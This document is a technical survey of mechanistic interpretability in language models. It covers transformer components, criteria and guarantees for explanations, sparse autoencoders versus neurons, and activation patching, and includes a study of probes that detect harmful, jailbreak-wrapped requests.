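# Explaining language model behaviour: open problems and achievable guarantees

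## What it means to explain a language model, and what a guarantee is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Explaining a model means describing how it gets from the text to the prediction, in terms that a person can follow and others can check. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for such explanations inside the network. They want to find out why a model made a mistake, predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried, and learn whether it behaves well in tests for the reasons its developers hope.

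Someone with full access to a trained language model can read every parameter and record every intermediate number, and still have no idea how the model will respond to a new prompt. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the parameters, which may number in the billions or trillions, start as random values, and an algorithm adjusts them slightly after each of trillions of attempts to predict the next word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. By this definition, a well-written explanation still fails if it helps with none of these goals.

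### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at one layer for one token are called an activation. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Much interpretability research uses it because it is tiny by present standards.

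Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Because the parts only ever add, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers wrote along the way. Researchers can therefore ask what a single part contributed. The contributions are not independent, though, since each part computes its own from what earlier parts wrote.

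Attention heads move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value. It then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

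with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The head mixes the tokens' values in these proportions, passes the mixture through one more matrix and adds the result to token $i$'s residual stream. The weights $A$ determine where information comes from, and the values determine what the head carries. An explanation of the weights alone leaves the other half open.

The MLP in each layer transforms every token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a larger number of units, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and maps the result back to the original size. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's vector into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. To produce longer text, it appends a token and repeats the process.

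### What there is to explain

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model answers "Mary". Explaining this answer could mean several different things.

A question about a language model can concern a single output, one component, or a behaviour over a range of inputs. Explaining why the model wrote "Mary" after this prompt means tracing what information reached the last token on one run, and the explanation may not hold for any other prompt. A question about one component, such as head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero), covers all text the head processes, including text where it has no bearing on the answer. A question about how GPT-2 small completes sentences of this kind covers a range of inputs, which someone has to define. Wang and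 colleagues defined it with 15 templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

An explanation of the whole model would cover every behaviour on every input. Nobody has one, even for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues needed 26 attention heads to account for most of one behaviour, and they left the MLPs largely unexamined. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) wrote programs to imitate the attention heads of four models and concluded that no model's heads are yet fully characterised.

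### One attention head, explained four ways

Some attention heads, called previous-token heads, put nearly all their weight on the token just before the current one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) discusses two of them in GPT-2 small, heads 2.2 and 4.11.

A circuit describes how the head works with other heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes two heads that work in sequence. The first copies information about the previous token into each token. The second, an induction head, searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the sentence about Mary and John, the previous-token head writes information about "John" into the residual stream at "went". At the second "John", the induction head uses that information to find "went". Its output marks "John" as a repeat,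 and later heads use this to suppress "John", which leaves "Mary". This explanation is a small graph with heads as nodes and flows of information as edges. Researchers test it by patching, which means replacing an activation in the running model and observing the output.

The explanation of the head can be written as the sentence "It attends to the token immediately before the current one." Anyone can read this, but it doesn't specify how strongly the head attends, on which texts, or what happens at the first token, which has no predecessor.

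A program has to settle these points. For a text of `n` tokens, two lines of Python give the full table of attention weights:

```python
A = numpy.eye(n, k=-1)   # each token attends to the one before it
A[0, 0] = 1              # the first token attends to itself
```

Hayes and colleagues asked for programs that output this kind of table, in which each row sums to 1 and no token attends to a later token. A researcher can compare the table with the real head's weights, or run the model with the table in their place. Strictly speaking, the program is wrong on every text longer than one token, because it assigns a weight of exactly 1 and the formula for $A$ can only approach 1. A true claim that the program matches the head must therefore allow a margin of error.

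A theorem can supply the margin. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, consider heads that encode position by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to its place in the text. They prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any maximum length $N$, such a head can have $A_{i,i-1} > 1-\varepsilon$ at every position that has a predecessor. The proof builds one. Give all tokens the same query $\psi$, and the same key, namely $\psi$ turned by one extra step $g$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

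$$\|\psi\|^2 \cos\big((j-i+1)\,g\big),$$

which reaches its maximum only at $j = i-1$, because with $g$ at one radian no whole number of steps makes a full turn. Lengthening $\psi$ widens the gap between the best score and the rest, and the weight on the previous token climbs towards 1. Barbero and colleagues also prove that a single head with no positional information cannot do this. If a token follows a copy of itself, the two copies have equal keys and so equal scores, and neither can receive more than half the weight.

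This theorem shows what some choice of weights can do, but proves nothing about a trained head. Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B whose construction resembles the one in their proof, but their evidence comes from inspecting the head. A theorem about the trained head would have to state that, for every text of at most $N$ tokens and every position after the first, this head puts more than $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight on the previous token. One counterexample would refute it. Gemma 7B also has a head that attends to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. At the "m" of "I'm", both heads attend to the apostrophe, so a careless choice of test text could lead someone to mistake one for the other.

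### Faithful, plausible, complete, minimal

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to its reader, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions. Its justifications can be plausible, but there is no assurance that they are faithful, because it learns what people accept as a reason and not what the model computes. They imagine a judge who reads such a justification next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's reasoning. A printout of all the model's parameters, by contrast, is perfectly faithful but unconvincing. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings measure only plausibility, since a person who could recognise a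 faithful explanation on sight would not need one.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation is simpler than the model and must therefore depart from it somewhere. That seems too strong as a general principle, because an explanation could be simpler by leaving out only details that don't affect the output. In practice, though, researchers' explanations of real language models are faithful to a degree. Wang and colleagues measured the average gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. The gap was 3.56 in the full model, and their circuit came within 0.46 of that, so they report that it achieves 87% of the model's performance.

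An explanation is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that an explanation can be faithful without being complete. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one succeeds. An explanation that names only one circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that the model will fail if that circuit is disabled. Real models have this kind of redundancy. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports three previous-token heads in one layer, each enough on its own to bring at least one strong induction head above chance, so an explanation that named only one of them would be incomplete.

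A minimal explanation contains nothing irrelevant. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes. Its output is the exclusive-or (XOR) of all six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first node passes on $x_2$, the second and third pass on $x_1$, the fourth and fifth compute the XOR of the two inputs, and the sixth is always 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the network's output is $x_2$.

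The first node alone gives the same result, so an explanation that lists all six nodes is faithful on every input but far from minimal. The set of the first three nodes isn't minimal either, although it looks minimal because removing any one of them breaks the match. Removing the second and third together leaves the first node, which is enough.

Authors also use "minimal" differently. Wang and colleagues count the two parallel circuits in their thought experiment together as a minimal explanation, because every part of each circuit matters once the other is disabled. Under Hadad and colleagues' definitions, the pair is not minimal, since one circuit alone matches the model.

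### Four grades of assurance

A guarantee is a statement, about a model or an explanation, that has a stated scope, an error bound and a set of assumptions. Much of the support researchers offer for explanations is weaker.

Testing a model on examples shows how it behaved on those inputs, and the results may carry over poorly to others. Wang and colleagues knew that GPT-2 small relies on spotting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence instead repeated the name that was already repeated, the share was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

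A statistical bound extends a test to inputs nobody tried, provided they come from the same source. Suppose someone draws 10,000 texts independently at random and counts a failure whenever the head puts less than 90% of its weight on the previous token anywhere in a text. No text fails. If the true share of failing texts is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

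$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003,$$

or 0.03%. Were the true rate any higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance, and that is the meaning of "95% confidence". A handy approximation is three divided by the number of tests, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean ones.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, prove a more general version for the size of a circuit's errors. By their formula, 59 random samples are enough for the largest error among them to exceed the 95th percentile of all errors, with 95% confidence. The samples have to be independent. When the two researchers crossed 1,000 prompts with 1,000 altered prompts they had a million pairs, but for the purpose of the bound they counted them as 1,000.

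The tester must also choose the explanation before drawing the sample. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines claims that some small set of attention heads carries the answer to a task with a success rate above a threshold. Testing every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and reporting whether any cleared the threshold led to false claims 38% of the time when the true success rate was just below it. The paper's alternative is a rule for when to stop testing and make the claim, which keeps the chance of a false claim below a chosen level whatever the model's mechanism.

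None of this protects against someone who chooses the input. The 0.03% bound limits how often failures occur in random draws, but does not rule them out. Suppose the head fails whenever it sees an odd phrase that occurs in one text in 100,000. Ten thousand random tests will miss the phrase about nine times in ten, but an adversary who knows it can include it in every input and raise the failure rate to 100%. Failures also tend to share features that an adversary can learn. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled ordinary sentences of the Mary-and-John type and found that the circuit differed most from the full model when the gift was romantic, a kiss or a necklace.

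A worst-case proof covers every input in a stated set, so an adversary confined to that set gains nothing. For a circuit $C$ in a model $G$, Hadad and colleagues require

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

where $f_G$ is the model's output, $f_C$ is the output with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. Outside $\mathcal{Z}$ the proof is silent. In their experiments, on image models, the set consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen images. The simplest proof is to check every case, and for the toy XOR network that means four inputs. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which already makes about 127 trillion texts of three tokens. A practical proof has to deal with many inputs at once, and that is the work of programs called verifiers.

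A heuristic estimate is a prediction computed from the model's weights under stated independence assumptions, without a proved error bound. Suppose the weights imply that the previous token's score beats its closest rival by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If we treat that lead as the sum of many small contributions that vary independently, so that it follows a bell curve, it vanishes about once in 3.5 million cases. Random testing would need about ten million tests without a failure to support that figure. But if the independence assumption fails because certain texts, such as a long run of one repeated word, push many of the contributions the same way at once, the true rate could be far higher, and we can't tell from the calculation how much higher.

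## Explaining activations by features

A previous-token head is easy to explain because its weights show which token it draws on. Most of a language model's computation can't be read this way. An activation consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and explaining it requires first dividing it into meaningful parts. MLP neurons are the obvious candidates. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts and trained additional networks to find better ones, but a series of studies in 2026 has reopened the question.

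### Why single neurons looked unreadable

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in one small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and early surveys suggested that hardly any neurons were easier to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) cites two surveys from 2023. In an Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for readability. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

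The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the features as an overcomplete set of directions that are not perpendicular to each other. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular.

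Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model must record three properties of a text: whether it is French, whether it is legal and whether it asks a question. It can use three directions, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The first number now changes with all three properties and the second with two of them, so neither represents a single property. The model can still recover a property's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with that property's direction. For example, a French text of strength 2 gives the activation $(2, 0)$, whose dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative values to zero leaves the correct strengths, 2 for French and 0 for the others.

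If the text is French and legal at strength 1 each, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The readout gives the right properties, but at half their strength. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once, and researchers exploit this sparsity to undo superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a replacement network that learns to rebuild activations from a short list of features. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, collect its activations at one layer and train the SAE on them. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder turns the activation $x$ into feature strengths $f$, and a decoder turns those into an estimate $\hat{x}$:

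$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ usually sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and together the columns form a dictionary with many more features than the activation has numbers. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), for example, uses 65,536 features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token. Training does not label the features, so a person or another language model has to work out what each one stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most.

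Training minimises a loss with two terms, which *Latent Terms* (2026) gives as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Designers usually fix the length of the decoder's columns, since otherwise training could lower the second term just by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ strongest features for each token.

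The two terms conflict, as the toy example shows. A text that is strongly French (2) and faintly legal (0.2) has the activation $2d_1 + 0.2d_2 = (1.9,\ 0.17)$. Suppose training has found the three correct directions, and the SAE uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, with no biases. The dot products are 1.9, −0.8 and −1.1, so the feature strengths are $(1.9, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $(1.9, 0)$. The squared error is 0.03, while the squared length of the activation is 3.64. The SAE has therefore captured over 99% of the activation's squared length but lost the information that the text is faintly legal.

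A better encoder could output $(2,\ 0.2,\ 0)$, which rebuilds the activation perfectly. Its loss would be $2.2\lambda$, while the loss of the cruder answer is $0.03 + 1.9\lambda$. The cruder answer has the lower loss for any $\lambda$ above 0.1, so training will favour leaving the faint feature out.

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder addresses part of that gap. It reads the input $u$ of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, again through sparse features:

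$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,u + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(u) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so a researcher can trace how it connects to features in later layers. Most transcoders imitate only MLPs, but *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) extends the idea to GPT-2's attention heads, using separate transcoders for queries and keys with about 10 to 20 active features per token. Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides ready-made SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

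### What the replacement loses

The usual measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained, $\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. It treats every part of the activation as equally important, which the model may not. Researchers therefore also splice the SAE into the running model, by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The prediction loss, written CE for cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) defines the share of the loss that a spliced-in SAE recovers as

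$$\frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\hat{x}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{x}},$$

where $CE_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activation is all zeros.

SAEs can score nearly perfectly on this measure while using too many features per token for anyone to read. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs that recover between 98.2% and 99.7% of the loss, and one trained on a hundredth of the usual data recovers 99.5%. But these SAEs have roughly 980 to 1,990 features active per token, so they don't provide the short list of features that made SAEs attractive.

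The measure is also lenient, because zeroing a whole layer's activation does so much damage that almost any replacement scores well. Suppose the model's loss is 2.5, rises to 12 with the activation zeroed, and is 2.7 with the SAE in place. The SAE recovers $9.3/9.5$, or 98%, yet a difference of 0.2 can be large for language models. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is old, and converting losses into computing power is uncertain, but it covered only one SAE at one layer. Explaining the whole model requires replacements at many layers, and errors from earlier replacements feed into later ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore gives separate scores for how well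 each MLP is reconstructed and how well the fully replaced model matches the original.

Some of the error is avoidable. In many models, one direction dominates the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs that set this direction aside during training and add it back afterwards. The unexplained variance in the rest of the activations fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%, and in most models the SAEs' top features matched much more often across training runs. All of these figures are averages over sample text, and proving a limit on the error for every input is much harder.

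### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had released a large set of SAEs called Gemma Scope, instead judged SAEs on a practical task. The task was to detect harmful requests, even when the prompt includes a jailbreak (text meant to get the model past its refusals).

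The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team compared it with sparse probes, which are restricted to a few SAE features. They expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

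They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful prompts carried one of four jailbreaks. Other prompts contained a harmful text but set only an innocuous task, such as counting its words. Another 3,850 prompts came mostly from different datasets and included two jailbreaks and two innocuous tasks that were not in the training prompts.

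The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe on the single best SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

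Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this was not a test of SAEs. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. Harmful intent, as the dataset labellers understood it, may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the team, replied that the size of the gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts.

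Marks's point seems right about the sparse probes, but it doesn't cover the team's results with ordinary linear probes, which they trained on the SAEs' reconstructions with no limit on the number of features. On familiar test prompts, these probes scored only 0.0018 below probes on the real activations, but on the unfamiliar prompts the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAEs. The SAEs had discarded information about harmfulness, much as the toy SAE discarded the legal content.

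Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic SAE research, partly because parallel work by others found SAEs disappointing for probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They did not conclude that SAEs are useless.

The main defence of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. A linear probe needs labels, so it can only find what someone has already named. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' experiment, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. The team cleaned up the formatting, which presumably improved the linear probe too, so the final comparison understates what the SAEs contributed. They think they might never have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. But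 they also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe. SAEs are therefore useful for discovery, but simpler tools can sometimes do the same job.

### The case for going back to neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that researchers paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it adds to the output. One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the authorship of the Gospel of John. By the old standard, which looks at what makes a neuron fire, this neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John". In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

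Cammarata also disputes the original evidence. In the best-known circuit said to show superposition, which Cammarata helped to find, a car feature in an image model seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that the model wasn't storing cars there, because nothing later in the network uses that combination. Cammarata proposes instead that neurons come to detect new things by association with what they already detect. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) have one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that this figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job.

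The fullest tests are in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose MLP layers consist of many separate blocks called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers reasoned that if neurons were useless as units of explanation, they would rarely have an identifiable role, would respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description to cover, or would be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict when they fire.

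To test for sparsity, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. To find out what the remaining activations do, they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

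AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was removed, putting the simulated values in its place repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model. Given the descriptions, a model could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

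The 95% is the least impressive of these numbers because most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. Telling real triggers from near misses would be harder. Any direction might also look tidy if one examines only its strongest activations, so Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines. A random direction mixes many neurons, and if such mixtures had equally few and equally clear modes, neurons would not be special. SAEs need the same kind of check, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score almost as well on interpretability as those trained on trained networks.

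The sparsity result has drawn the most specific criticism. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire left untouched one expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, or 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together. The post also tests 23 open models under the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. How hard an explanation is to read depends on the number of neurons rather than the share, so this kind of sparsity does not make a large model easy to read.

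Most of those neurons may not matter for any one behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost perfectly for its choice between singular and plural verbs, which is about the same number of units as when SAE features are used. They also explain that neurons did badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had used the MLP's output, after its final matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits were about 100 times smaller when the neurons were measured before this mixing.

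Results on general text are more limited. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons in the same model that repeatedly work together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". When the researchers removed all the other neurons in those layers, except four that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of all prompts, the predictions barely changed. But groups like this explained the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers for only 3.3%. The researchers can't yet tell how much of the remainder is due to their search method and how much to computations that really are spread over many neurons.

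Evidence also suggests that neurons mix features when a network has too little capacity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model designed so that only a few neurons fire at a time. Its neurons are highly interpretable, and the paper traces how compressing them produces polysemanticity.

If the case for neurons holds, researchers could skip the replacement network. They would have no reconstruction error to account for and nothing extra to train, and they could follow the same units throughout the model's training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* partly supports this case, finding that many transcoder features are effectively neurons. Using neurons might not make interpretability more useful in practice, though. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search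 does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's test of SAE features had roughly the same result. Neurons also exist only in the MLPs, so attention would still need separate treatment.

### Missing features, splitting and curved concepts

An SAE can only identify features that are in its dictionary, and no one knows how many are missing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on a single subject area with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and found that the specialised ones explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance. The general SAEs had evidently missed structure that an SAE can learn.

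Enlarging the dictionary creates a different problem, because features split. A small dictionary may have one feature for cars where a larger one has separate features for sports cars, taxis and vans. Neither is wrong, and the training loss doesn't show which level of detail the model uses. Cammarata reports that neurons split too, with one neuron for cars in a small image model and neurons for many specific kinds of car in larger versions.

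The sparsity penalty can also distort features. Suppose "Paris" always comes with "city", and their directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Representing both at strength 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A merged feature of length 1 that points halfway between them rebuilds the activation equally well at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "Paris" feature that includes the city part, and a "city" feature that does not fire on Paris. Researchers call this absorption. Because of it, a feature that looks like "city" in every example where it fires can still fail to fire on some cities, and those cities will not be among the examples.

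More fundamentally, some concepts may not be single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines concepts that form curves or surfaces in the space of activations. The days of the week could be one such concept. If a model places them at equal steps around a circle, it can add three days by rotating three sevenths of a turn. An SAE might represent this circle as seven features, one per day. Each feature would be accurate, but the list would not show that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday, and the rotation would look like an arbitrary mapping from each day to another.

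Something like this occurs in trained models. Feucht and colleagues, cited by Shilov and colleagues, found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that do addition, both in sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups that respond in cycles of different lengths. A cycle of ten, for example, can represent a number's last digit but not its size, so an accurate description of any one neuron would leave out most of how the model adds.

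## Explaining behaviour by circuits

A list of features or neurons describes what a model represents at one layer, but not how the model gets from the prompt to its answer. Researchers try to describe that process as a circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph of the model's computation that carries out a specific task. The subgraph's nodes were attention heads in the Mary-and-John example, but they can also be MLPs, neurons or transcoder features. Most of the evidence for circuits comes from patching.

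### Patching, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find out where the model handles the landmark, a researcher first runs it on a prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, say the output of one MLP, with the saved one. All later layers compute from the altered value. If "Paris" is now more likely, that MLP's output carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest.

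The usual measure is a logit difference. If $z$ is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", the effect of a patch is the share of the gap between the two ordinary runs that it closes:

$$\frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{Colosseum}}}{z_{\text{Louvre}} - z_{\text{Colosseum}}}.$$

If $z$ is 4 on the Colosseum prompt, −4 on the Louvre prompt and 2 after the patch, the effect is 0.25. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure partly because it also detects components that make the right answer less likely.

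The choice of second prompt determines which components patching can identify. Patching from the same sentence in Italian would locate where the model represents the language. Patching from the Louvre prompt will miss any component that only detects that the completion should be a place, since this is true of both prompts.

The direction of the patch matters too. Noising copies activations from the changed run into the clean run and shows which ones the model needs for its answer. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the changed run and shows which ones are enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the combination. Noising either component breaks the answer. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head alone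 does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Someone who only denoised would therefore overlook the head. If two components are each enough on their own, noising them one at a time misses both, because the other still produces the answer.

### How patching misleads

Real models contain such spare parts. When GPT-2 small processes the Mary-and-John sentences, certain heads copy the right name to the output. If researchers disable one, backup heads that normally contribute little take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues that backups make up about 70% of the lost effect. Disabling a head that adds 3 to a logit would then lower the logit by only about 0.9. That drop is usually still visible, but it badly understates the head's normal role. Denoising works better here because it tests whether a head is enough by itself.

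Patching can also put a model into a state that no input would produce. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on the disc's edge, but replacing the second coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with that of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves that, for almost any shape of natural activations, swapping single coordinates must eventually produce a point outside that shape. The paper also reports similar drift in three popular methods.

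The drift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem when it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to the model's normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues add a training term that keeps learned interventions close to natural activations. This reduced the drift in a 7-billion-parameter model without reducing accuracy, though they present it only as a first step. A simpler precaution is to patch in activations from real prompts, which tends to disturb a model less than setting activations to zero. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that lie far outside the normal range.

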